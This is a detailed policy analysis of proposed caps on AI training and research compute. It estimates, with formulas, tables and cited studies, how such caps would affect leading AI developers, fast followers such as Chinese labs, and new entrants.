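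If every developer had the same limit, the company with the most chips could no longer use its surplus for extra experiments. A company with better methods would keep what it already knew but have less compute for discovering more. The company with the most customers would lose least, because compute for serving them would remain unlimited. If the limit were instead a percentage increase on each developer's own past research compute, the present ratios between developers would continue.

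A research limit alone would allow sudden jumps in the size of the largest run. A company whose final runs normally take a fifth of its research compute could put the whole year's allowance into one model and train it with five times as much compute as usual. A cap on single runs would therefore still be useful as a backstop.

The broader limit is also harder to enforce. An inspector would have to distinguish research from work for customers, when both may use the same model on the same chips. An AI agent fixing a customer's software performs much the same operations as one fixing the code for its developer's next training run. Leading developers with large customer businesses would have the most room to disguise research as customer work.

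### Minimum shares for customers and safety

Under the AI Futures Project's minimums, at least 70% of compute goes to outside customers and at least 25% to published safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. The group prefers to start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it once the arrangement works.

Because the limit is a share of total compute, the company with the most compute is allowed to do the most capability research, regardless of how much it did before. Suppose company A has 100 units of compute and uses 60 for capability research, while company B has 80 units and uses 72. Under the minimum shares, A may use 5 units and B only 4, so A moves ahead of B. The same reversal happens wherever a company with less compute had been doing more capability research than one with more.

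To gain one more unit for capability research, a company has to add twenty units of compute, sell fourteen to customers and spend five on published safety work. That would be hard for a laboratory with excellent researchers but few users.

The AI Futures Project's proposal requires companies to publish their safety research, because regulators will struggle to distinguish it from capability research. A company that used its safety compute to make better models would pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors. In its modelling, the group assumes that safety research will still produce some capability progress, equivalent to using another 5% of compute for capability research.

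How much this helps followers depends on how well they can use what others publish. Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute and a follower has 20, and their own capability research comes to 5 units and 1 unit. Their published safety work also produces progress equivalent to 5 more units from the leader and 1 more from the follower. If both could make full use of those 6 units, their totals would be 11 and 7, and the leader's advantage would shrink from 5x to about 1.6x. This is an upper limit because the proposal lets companies withhold some code, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture.

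The table compares the three rules on the assumption that the first two set the same limit for every developer.

| Basis of the lead | Cap on the largest run | Limit on all research compute | Minimum shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Cannot train a larger model, but can run more experiments and inference | Loses its advantage in research, but can serve more customers | Keeps its advantage in research |
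| Methods | Rivals cannot outspend it on a single run | Keeps its present methods but finds new ones more slowly | Publishes some of its advances and may fall behind a company with more chips |
| Customers and revenue | Keeps its income but cannot buy a larger run | Loses least | Gains, because sales to customers allow more research |

### What happens to the spare chips

Companies can still earn money from chips that the cap bars from training larger models by using them to serve customers. If a company used half its chips for research and the cap now limits it to a quarter, it has 50% more capacity to sell. If all the leading companies sell their extra capacity at once, prices will probably fall. Users would gain, and so would companies with enough demand to keep their chips busy at the lower price. A company with few customers might earn very little from its extra capacity.

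A cap would prevent the owners of training infrastructure from recovering some of what they paid. The fast networks that join tens of thousands of chips for a single huge training run are worth less if nobody may carry out such a run. A developer that rents its chips can let the contract expire and leave part of the loss with the data centre's owner, but a developer that built its own data centre cannot. The sums involved could make a cap hard to sustain politically. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported in July 2026 that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI. That figure measures investors' exposure, not their losses under a cap, but it suggests that many people would want the cap relaxed if share prices fell.

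If the cap collapsed, the developer with the most chips would have an immediate advantage. While all developers follow the same path, a leader with five times a follower's chips may be training models of the same size, but once the cap ends, it can train one five times as large. Any developer that expected the cap to collapse would therefore have a reason to keep buying chips it could not yet use for training.

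Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* makes a related criticism of the plan in *AI 2040*, which pauses software progress from about 2030 while the stock of chips continues to grow. Forethought estimates that total compute rises about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors, about five times faster. If the agreement broke down in 2033, the explosion would be 25 (5²) times faster than without the plan. In 2040 it would be about 600 (5⁴) times faster, so a process that would have taken a year might take a day.

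A growth cap on training runs could produce a similar stockpile. If the world's AI compute grew 2.5x a year, as sales do now, it would increase almost 100-fold in five years, and the same formula would again give a factor of 25. The comparison is loose because a growth cap does not pause software, so developers would already have used some of the improved methods. Plan A would instead leave published but forbidden algorithms that a defector could adopt all at once.

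Forethought also expects more companies and countries to acquire enough compute for such an explosion during the 2030s, and one of them might act in secret before the leader did. In Plan A, the United States' share of the world's compute falls from 80% before the deal to 35% by 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%. If the agreement collapsed, American companies would face much stronger competition than they did when it began.

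Kokotajlo's proposal to destroy data centres if the deal breaks down depends on each side placing them where the other can reach them. Forethought doubts that a side that had been cheated would carry out the threat, because the cheat might destroy its data centres in return, and it would gain little if the cheat had already copied its best models elsewhere. The essay leans towards stopping the construction of chips and chip factories first and letting software advance slowly, because adding compute later is easier than persuading people to destroy it. That would leave much less spare compute to fight over. It would also keep chip ownership roughly as it is today, which benefits the companies and countries that already have the most.

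### The charge that leaders want to keep rivals out

Critics have accused leading companies of seeking limits to protect themselves. In September, Karpf objected to letting the current winner set the pace. Freedom Bunker reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta responded to Amodei's first essay by telling AI companies to police themselves without a "cartel". It also reports that the commentator Ed Dowd saw an attempt to impose the leaders' standards on open-source rivals. Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China through "regulatory monopolies". After Amodei's second essay on 30 November, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that frontier companies with many lawyers would write the rules and keep others out.

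Amodei's proposals would not bind most start-ups. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants the law to apply only to frontier companies, and he prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power. Le Pogam's objection matters most for a company about to become a frontier developer, which would have to meet the requirements just as it began to compete with the leaders.

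The usual reply is that limits hurt leading developers most. Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. OpenAI similarly says that its September pause in training and evaluation came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI added that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

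President Trump also thought that strong regulation would hurt the leaders, but he took this as a reason to dismiss their appeals. On 14 September he asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for rules that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. If he is right about the harm, the companies are hardly asking for a protected market. Any that do expect to benefit must have milder rules in mind than he does.

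Statements about sacrifice are hard for outsiders to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the delayed run. It also notes that the company's stock-market prospectus warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". The prospectus is better evidence than an essay because a false statement in it carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but an index provider was adding the stock to its indexes the same day, so the rise does not show what investors thought of the delay.

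Anthropic's wider record is also disputed. Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. Diario TI reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI thinks Anthropic lobbies for minimal oversight despite what its chief executive writes.

Even a real sacrifice by one company is weak evidence of how a general rule would affect it. A company that slows down alone loses ground to every rival, but if all of them slow in proportion, it may lose sales and still keep its rank. Amodei's proposed waiting period, for example, would bar a company from using a much more capable model to develop the next one for 60 to 90 days. Suppose the leader finishes its model 90 days before the follower and both must wait 75 days. The follower can then start using its own model for research 90 days after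 the leader, so the gap is unchanged. But if the follower's model is not a large enough advance to trigger the wait, or the follower is outside American jurisdiction, the gap falls to 15 days.

The objection that a cap entrenches leading developers is strongest against caps based on each developer's own baseline and against minimum shares. It is weaker against a shared growth path, because the leader can no longer train a larger model than anyone else.

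### Evidence from European football

UEFA, European football's governing body, adopted rules in 2010 that offer some evidence on how limits can protect established leaders. The Financial Fair Play regulations required clubs in UEFA competitions to keep their spending roughly within their football income. A club could lose €5 million over a monitoring period, or initially up to €45 million if its owners covered the excess. Spending on stadiums and youth training did not count.

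The rule limits a club with a rich owner and few supporters much more than an established club. Suppose one club earns €400 million a year and another earns €100 million. If the smaller club's owner adds €200 million, it can spend three quarters as much as its rival. If both clubs can spend only what they earn, it can spend a quarter as much.

In *Financial Fair Play in European Football* (2014), Thomas Peeters and Stefan Szymanski used an economic model of clubs' decisions to simulate the likely effects of the break-even rule. They found that it could substantially reduce players' pay and the share of revenue that clubs spent on wages, while strengthening the position of the traditional top clubs. The rule could therefore make clubs more financially stable and their ranking harder to change.

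The closest AI equivalent of the football rule would be a requirement that developers reserve a minimum share of their compute for outside customers. A wealthy backer could buy a new laboratory any number of chips, but the laboratory could use them for research only in proportion to what it sold. A shared growth path has no such link to revenue, so the football result is less relevant to it. The study also simulated the rule's effects instead of measuring what happened over the following decade. Football clubs hire from a limited pool of players, whereas an AI developer can overtake a richer rival by finding a method that needs less compute.

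## Fast followers that are allowed to catch up

A fast follower can close its gap with the leader by using more compute, adopting methods that spread from the leader, or distilling the leader's models. Of these, a cap on the size of training runs directly restricts only compute. It does much less to limit the other two, although a leader that slows down gives its followers less to borrow.

### Borrowed methods and distillation

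Methods spread through published papers, researchers who change employers, reverse engineering, and theft. None of this adds to a follower's FLOP count. The follower still has to test a borrowed method on its own models, but a cap on the size of the largest training run would not restrict these experiments. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that better algorithms multiply the value of compute instead of replacing it, and that finding them takes many experiments. If so, a limit on all research compute would slow a follower's own discoveries more than its copying.

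In distillation, a follower sends many questions and tasks to a stronger model, keeps the best answers and trains its own model to reproduce them. The most compute-intensive part runs on the stronger model's chips. Ten million answers of 2,000 tokens each contain 20 billion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on all of these answers would therefore take about 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, roughly one four-thousandth of a 10²⁶ FLOP run.

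The follower's model must already be fairly capable to benefit from distillation, so its developer still has to pay for pretraining. Anthropic similarly says that Chinese laboratories need a minimum amount of compute to distil effectively. It gives no figure, but a follower that already trains with 10²⁶ FLOP has presumably passed the minimum.

Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models. It sells those models and wants tighter export controls, so it is hardly neutral. But it also cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation the "back door" the country's laboratories depend on, and a former ByteDance researcher who described it as a shortcut that lets laboratories avoid building their own data. It remains unclear how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from distillation.

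Regulators could try to count the stronger model's training compute toward the follower's limit. If all developers were on the same growth path, a follower could not distill any model already at the limit, because that model's compute plus the follower's own would exceed it. Enforcement would be difficult because an inspector watching the follower's chips would see ordinary training on text and would have to prove where the text came from.

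### Turning a gap in compute into a delay

If a leader's largest run uses R times as much compute as a follower's, and the follower's runs grow by a factor of G each year, the follower reaches the size of the leader's present run after

ln R / ln G

years. This is why a 58% cap stretches the delay behind a fivefold gap from one year to about 3.5, even if the follower grows by the same percentage as the leader.

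A given gap in capability also represents more time when progress slows. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale by linking the benchmarks through models tested on more than one of them. The frontier had risen by about 0.55 points a year, and the ten best models at the time were within about 0.2 points of each other, or a little over four months of progress. If a cap had halved the frontier's yearly rise, the same 0.2 points would have taken almost nine months.

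Better methods shorten the delay because they reduce the compute that a follower needs. If the compute required for a given capability falls by a factor of a each year, the delay becomes

ln R / (ln G + ln a).

When a is large, the follower depends less on growing its training runs, so the cap adds less to its delay. But estimates of a differ enormously.

### How fast the cost of catching up falls

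The lower estimates are surprisingly close. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, compares three of them. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8x reduction per year. Amodei guessed about 4x in 2025, and a comparison of open models gave about 3x after correcting for cheaper hardware.

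Newer estimates are higher. Ho and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about 6x a year, with a range from 1x to 50x. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. It fits a line to the models that reached a given capability with the least training compute between 2023 and 2025. The older figure of 3x comes from models released between 2012 and 2023 and mainly covers pretraining, while the MIRI estimate includes the later stages of training.

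These numbers partly measure different things. Frontier progress is how much more capability a leader gets from the same compute as its methods improve, while catch-up progress is how much less compute a developer needs to match an existing model. The developer catching up knows that the goal is reachable, may have read how others reached it, and can distil from the existing model, whereas the leader had no stronger model to copy. The compute needed to catch up could therefore fall quickly even in a year when the frontier barely moved.

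Catch-up estimates may also exaggerate real gains. Later developers can train for known benchmarks, and newer models more often reason at length before answering, which moves some of the compute from training to use. One reader of the *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* post found it plausible, if perhaps slightly high, that the cost of reaching benchmark scores falls 16x to 26x a year, but thought the post's estimate was too high for catch-up progress itself. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold.

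For a follower with a fifth of the leader's compute, the formula gives the following delays.

| Yearly fall in compute needed for a given capability | Delay when runs grow 5x a year | Delay when runs grow 58% a year | Increase in the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 42 months | 3.5x |
| 3x | 7 months | 12 months | 1.7x |
| 6x | 6 months | 9 months | 1.5x |
| 16x | 4 months | 6 months | 1.4x |
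| 60x | 3 months | 4 months | 1.3x |

If MIRI's range is right, even a strict own-baseline cap would delay this follower by only a month or two. At 3x a year, the delay would be more than five months. Both estimates assume that methods improve as fast under the cap as they did before it.

That assumption may be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its extrapolated efficiency gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes between 2017 and 2023. Developers replaced the LSTM, an older network design, with the transformer, and later found a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes save more at larger scales, so much of the measured progress may have come from growing training budgets instead of a steady supply of new ideas. If a cap reduced the yearly fall from 6x to 3x, the follower's delay would double from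 six months to twelve.

The benefit of borrowed methods may depend on scale too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) writes an extreme version of this possibility as

C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is capability, A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. When A already exceeds T, copying better methods adds nothing, and a follower with a fifth of the leader's compute has only a twenty-fifth of its measured capability. The follower then needs bigger runs before it can use what it has borrowed. The same appendix suggests, however, that a long constraint on compute might lead researchers to develop methods that suit small runs. Followers would gain from that.

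### What a slower leader does to China

The AI Futures Project applies this reasoning to China in its August post on pacing the American frontier. The group estimates that the United States leads by about four to eight months in raw capability, and that China would take about a year to catch up if American development stopped. It expects catching up to take longer than the current lead because Chinese companies would have no new American models to distil or algorithms to use.

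If China needed a year to cover four to eight months of American progress, it would progress at a third to two thirds of the present pace. That would mean it depends heavily on the leader, but the AI Futures Project gives no calculation for either estimate. Anthropic puts the American lead at several months or more but calls such estimates uncertain.

A growth cap would slow the leader without stopping it, so the effect would be smaller than under a full halt. Suppose the United States leads by six months, and half of China's progress comes from its own work and half from copying. If American progress fell to half its present speed and the copied part slowed with it, China would advance at three quarters of its present speed. It would then need two years to close the gap, compared with one year if its progress didn't slow at all. Its progress would probably slow further as it caught up, because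 it would have less left to copy.

Slowing down might also preserve the American lead at the level of capability that matters most. American companies cannot yet protect their models against a determined foreign government, so if they raced to superhuman AI, China might steal it soon afterwards. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could be further ahead when such systems arrive if development slowed and security improved rapidly. This depends on security improving faster than Chinese developers do on their own.

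Anthropic thinks that tighter export controls and action against distillation could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. A critic of *AI 2040: Plan A* is much less sure that China will fall behind and points to its strength in electricity, robots and manufacturing. An author from the AI Futures Project replied that neither of them was confident about it.

### Followers outside the cap

A follower bound by a shared growth path stops gaining on the leader when it reaches the limit, but a follower outside the cap can keep growing faster. If its runs keep growing 4x a year while the leader's grow 58%, it will train with 2.5 times the leader's compute a year after catching up. A purely American cap would therefore need some provision for Chinese companies that approached the frontier. The AI Futures Project says the United States could speed up again.

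An outside follower may not be able to get enough chips to grow that fast. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another study it cites estimates that stronger export controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

But a cap on single runs would prevent the leader from turning most of that advantage into a larger model. If the largest permitted American run used 2% of American compute, China could match it with 22% of its own. A government willing to concentrate its chips in one project could do that, but it would have fewer left for experiments and customers.

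Some followers outside a cap also train in other countries. According to a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance train their leading models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. American export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. A cap that applied to data centres as well as to developers could cover these training runs if the host countries joined it.

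Countries might join a cap more readily if it let them catch up. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a proposal for a US–China limit on new data centres, would invite other nations to join and might let them build more to serve their own populations. Similarly, with training runs, a follower has little reason to accept a cap on growth from its own baseline, which would preserve its disadvantage, but it may accept inspection in return for permission to reach the frontier.

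### Publishing all the research

AI 2040 goes further than letting followers buy more chips. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists spreading power across more companies and countries among the plan's aims. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the scenario, recommends "total research transparency", under which developers would carry out frontier research in monitored data centres and immediately publish nearly all their algorithms, code and experiments. Model weights, much of the training data and some sensitive settings would stay secret. Anyone could buy compute in these centres and run experiments with the same access as a leading company's own researchers.

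To protect the weights, the centres would limit all outgoing information to about one megabyte per second. A thief with the whole connection would need 23 days to copy out a trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter. The centres would auction the right to send information out and place a copy of everything sent in a free public database.

Sharing research would let followers use the leader's algorithms. It would also give them more time, because governments that could see each other's research would find it easier to agree on a slower pace. The leader would gain less from discovering new methods, since its rivals would have them immediately.

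The supplement also roughly guesses that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak with total transparency, 47% if auditors released only edited reports, and 14% if researchers and auditors had to stay inside a sealed facility. If those shares apply to progress measured in orders of magnitude, outsiders would gain 4.7x, 3.0x or 1.4x from a tenfold improvement. The writers say they are not security experts and would welcome better forecasts.

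Publication would help less if good data matters more than good algorithms. Epoch AI suspects that most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data. The plan keeps much of the training data secret, so a follower could know exactly how the leader trained its model and still lack the data to train an equal one. Distillation might supply some of that data.

The supplement acknowledges that leading companies and much of the US executive branch would probably oppose the idea. Companies might also avoid safety research that could make them look bad, because they could not hide the results. The AI Futures Project considers full publication less attractive if the United States does it alone than if it is part of an international agreement, though that depends partly on whether Chinese companies would steal the methods anyway.

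In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter objected that AI has advanced so quickly because research is published openly. Google published the transformer design, for example, and its competitors built their businesses on it. The commenter feared that someone would publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted to restrict advanced knowledge to researchers with security clearance. A co-author of the plan replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such an algorithm, each could use it secretly.

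The objection is serious if an algorithm like that exists. If the best methods need very large runs, publishing them mainly helps followers with many chips. Forethought suggests favoring such methods so that secret projects cannot use them. Rodriguez and Cox report that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones, but that conclusion also assumes that large amounts of compute remain necessary.

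### Whether more leaders would be safer

The strongest argument for letting followers catch up concerns power. If AI systems come to do most important work, a few companies in one country could control much of the economy, and their government could pressure them to spy on people or spread propaganda. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* argues that this is less likely when many companies in many countries have similar systems. Users could change suppliers, and citizens whose own country's AI misled them might be able to use one from abroad.

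However, close competition can make each developer less careful. Anthropic argues that if Chinese laboratories are level with or just behind American ones, companies on both sides will feel more pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. It adds that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. A growth cap that bound everyone would ease the pressure to train larger models, but companies would still compete on methods and release dates.

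A lead can also give a company time for safety work. A company that is six months ahead can spend up to six months making its systems safer before a rival overtakes it. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, calls this "burning a lead". If followers catch up, a company can't delay like this without being overtaken unless its rivals slow down too. Carlsmith thinks a joint slowdown may be possible because a country that expects its rival to hold back can have good reason to do the same. With more countries at the frontier, though, each has to trust more rivals.

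Adding developers raises the total risk even if each one is equally careful. The AI Futures Project gives an example in which three frontier companies each run a 1% risk of catastrophe per month. If these risks are independent, the total risk over 17 months is about 40%. With six companies, it would be about 64%, and each would have to halve its monthly risk to bring the total back to 40%. The increase would probably be smaller in practice, because companies use similar methods, so their risks would overlap, and published research might help all of them find mistakes.

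If more countries became powerful, it would also be harder to carry out Plan A's threat to destroy a cheat's data centres. Forethought considers what would happen if Europe caught up. If only China could reach some of Europe's data centres, the United States would have to rely on China to act against them, and China and Europe might instead cheat together.

Forethought also worries that if Plan A collapsed, China would have the leading algorithms as well as more compute, and might win the race that followed. It thinks a Chinese victory would probably lead to a global dictatorship, but still judges that the plan reduces the danger of AI takeover more than it raises the danger of Chinese dominance.

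A follower that catches up inside an agreement has to accept inspection and cannot train a larger model than the leader, so its arrival spreads power but adds some risk. If it catches up outside the agreement, it brings the same risks without those limits. An own-baseline cap that permanently holds followers back gives them a reason to stay out, so even a government that would rather have fewer rivals has reason to let them catch up within the agreement.

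## New entrants that start far below the frontier

An entrant has to pay for a large training run before it has a model to sell. If the largest runs keep growing 5x a year, joining the frontier will soon cost more than almost any newcomer could raise. A growth cap would keep that cost nearly constant, although money is not the only thing newcomers lack.

### What a frontier run costs with and without a cap

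The cost of the largest training run is multiplied by G/p each year, where G is the yearly growth factor of the run's compute and p is the yearly growth factor of the compute that a dollar buys. If p is 1.35, a fairly cautious figure, the cost rises 17% a year under a cap of 58% yearly compute growth (1.58/1.35 = 1.17). If compute grows 5x a year instead, the cost is multiplied by 3.7 each year.

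Hardware has improved faster than that since 2023, by 49% a year according to Epoch AI, and at that rate the yearly increases are 6% and 3.4x. A longer series gives a rate between the two. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers chips released from 2007 to 2025. Among each year's best chips, speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a standard precision for AI training, grew 68.7% a year and launch prices grew 22.7%, which implies that performance per dollar grew about 37% a year.

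Converting these rates into dollars requires a rough starting price. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If it averages 40% of that speed, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 350 million chip-hours, or 120,000 H100s running for 120 days. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $700 million.

| Yearly growth of the largest run | Yearly growth in cost if p = 1.35 | Cost after five years | Yearly growth in cost if p = 1.49 | Cost after five years |
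|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58% (the cap) | 1.17x | $1.5 billion | 1.06x | $940 million |
| 2.5x (as chip sales grow now) | 1.9x | $15 billion | 1.7x | $9.3 billion |
| 5x (recent trend) | 3.7x | $490 billion | 3.4x | $300 billion |

A cost of $300 billion for one model is too high to be a realistic forecast. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projects that the whole industry's capital spending on AI will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. Growth of 2.5x is more plausible over five years, and the run would still cost about ten times as much as under the cap.

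Epoch AI finds that recorded costs have risen 3.5x a year, roughly the calculated rate. An older paper, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), estimates growth of 2.4x a year since 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0x to 3.1x, counting energy and a share of the chips' purchase price. At 2.4x, the $700 million run would become a $56 billion run in five years.

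The 6% rise in the cost of the largest permitted run under the cap is an average. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The largest permitted run would cost 58% more in a year when performance per dollar didn't improve, and 21% less in a year when it doubled. Entrants that rent chips also face changes in rental prices. By May 2026, the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% since the start of the year, so a run 58% larger on the same type of chip would have cost about twice as much as the smaller run at the start of the year.

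A cap mainly helps a developer that needs several years to raise money and build a team, because the price of a frontier run will have changed little by the time the developer is ready. The cap does not lower that price when it first takes effect. The developer must also pay for experiments. If the final run takes a fifth of its research compute, a $700 million run implies a research compute budget of $3.5 billion, although an entrant that follows published methods could manage with less.

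### Whether a cap would free chips for newcomers

The five leading laboratories together probably used less than half of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15%, OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20%, and those two plus xAI used 20 to 30%. Google DeepMind and Meta's frontier laboratory used perhaps another 15%. Epoch AI calls these figures more tentative than its usual work.

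The world then had about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation. The 120,000 chips needed for a frontier run are less than 1% of that, so the hardware for an entrant's run already exists outside the leading laboratories.

A cap could free somewhat more compute. If the five laboratories use 40% of the world's compute and put a seventh of it into final training runs, halving the compute for those runs would release about 3% of the world total, or 460,000 H100-equivalents. That is enough for almost four simultaneous runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A seventh is roughly OpenAI's proportion in 2024, if final runs took a fifth of its research compute.

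But the laboratories would release those chips only if they had no better use for them, and customer demand is strong. When xAI decided in 2026 to rent out its Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, Anthropic rented all of it. It agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for that site and part of Colossus 2. A start-up could have trained a frontier-sized model on less than half of Colossus 1, but it would have had to outbid Anthropic.

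If current trends continue, the compute market will become tighter for newcomers. In Epoch AI's illustration, Anthropic and OpenAI start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year, while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five years. A cap on individual training runs would do little to prevent this because it leaves inference unlimited.

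An entrant also depends on a few large companies for compute. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's share alone at about a quarter. All but Meta rent chips to other companies, and some also train models that compete with their customers' models. A start-up has to accept the terms they offer, while a laboratory inside one of these companies can bargain for capacity internally.

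### What money for chips does not buy

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that training runs routinely fail partway and restart from an earlier saved copy. They ask whether a legal compute limit should count the repeated work twice. The answer could matter a great deal to an entrant, because experienced developers are better at preventing and repairing failures. If an entrant loses 30% of its compute to failures and the lost compute counts toward the limit, a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP leaves 7 × 10²⁴ for the model it releases. A rule that ignored failed work would help entrants, but experienced developers could label useful experiments as failures to avoid counting them.

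Having chips isn't enough to attract people who know how to use them. Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented, but it still had to offer researchers enormous pay packages. In May 2026, Epoch AI still described Meta as spending heavily to catch up.

Public text for pretraining is probably a smaller obstacle. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a comparison in which most older web datasets differed in training efficiency by at most a factor of three. Newcomers would have more trouble getting private data, such as records of how customers use a model.

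New entrants also lack customers. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, although some Chinese models are not far behind in quality. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, enough for fourteen training runs at $700 million each.

Compliance costs are hardest on small developers because much of the work is the same at any size. Reporting and audits that cost $20 million a year would equal 0.05% of Anthropic's current annual rate of spending on compute, but 20% of a start-up's $100 million budget. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect developers to keep their models just below legal limits, which would lead regulators to investigate how they train. If American states defined training compute differently, a newcomer might have to calculate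 the compute for the same run in several ways.

### Methods that pay off only at large scale

A newcomer can read about most of the methods behind today's models, but it may need large training runs to benefit from them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tests this using the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to match an old one.

The researchers first removed improvements, including better optimisers and ways of encoding word order, one at a time from a small transformer. Most saved less than a factor of two. The improvements tested, including the switch from the older LSTM design, gave a combined gain of 7.9x. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7x, so the improvements partly overlapped.

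The paper then compares transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. The transformer's advantage was 7.9x at a modest level of performance and 29x at a higher one, so the same published design is worth more to a developer with more compute. By extrapolating the curves, the paper estimates that progress between 2012 and 2023 reduced the compute needed for training by a factor of 3,360 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, but perhaps by a factor of only about 20 at 10¹⁶ FLOP.

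The value of published methods strengthens the case for letting newcomers start with large runs. A company limited to a small yearly increase over its own tiny baseline would lose some of that value as well as the compute. On a shared growth path, a well-funded entrant could use those methods at full scale immediately.

An entrant would still have trouble discovering new methods. If an improvement looks minor in small tests, only developers that can run large tests will learn its value. A cap could make such discoveries rarer for everyone, and the paper warns that regulatory limits on compute may slow algorithmic progress. But an entrant whose runs are still growing towards the limit could keep benefiting from older discoveries while the leader waited for new ones.

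The study's evidence comes from models with at most 29 million parameters, so its largest estimates extrapolate far beyond the models tested. It also stops at 2023, before reinforcement learning became a major part of training, and other researchers might find settings that make LSTMs scale better. The study is better evidence that scale has mattered than it is for any exact multiplier.

### Whether small budgets converge on large ones

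Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that "meek" models, trained on small fixed budgets, will eventually come close to the best ones. (Gundlach and Thompson also led the study of scale-dependent methods.) Their argument uses loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which falls with effective compute C as

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7.

No amount of compute takes a model's loss below 1.7, and each further reduction takes more compute than the last. In the paper's main example, a small developer spends $1,000 on each model, year after year. Better hardware (1.4x a year) and better methods (2.8x) still raise its effective compute 3.9x a year. The leader gets the same improvements and also raises its spending 3.6x a year, so its effective compute grows 14x a year. The gap in loss between them widens for about three years and then shrinks,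 because the leader has little loss left to remove.

A growth cap brings an entrant and the leader closer sooner. Suppose the entrant spends a constant amount on each run and starts at 10²⁵ FLOP, while the leader starts at 5 × 10²⁶. The results below show where they stand after five years, using the paper's formula with its 2.8x for methods and the newer 1.49x for hardware.

| | At the start | Leader's runs grow 58% a year | Leader's runs grow 5x a year |
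|---|---|---|---|
| Entrant's loss minus leader's loss | 0.065 | 0.023 | 0.037 |
| Entrant's loss above 1.7, divided by leader's | 1.8 | 1.9 | 4.7 |

The difference in loss shrinks even without a cap. The ratio is less encouraging for the entrant, because it more than doubles without a cap and stays almost constant with one. Whether the entrant can compete therefore depends on whether the difference or the ratio better reflects what customers pay for.

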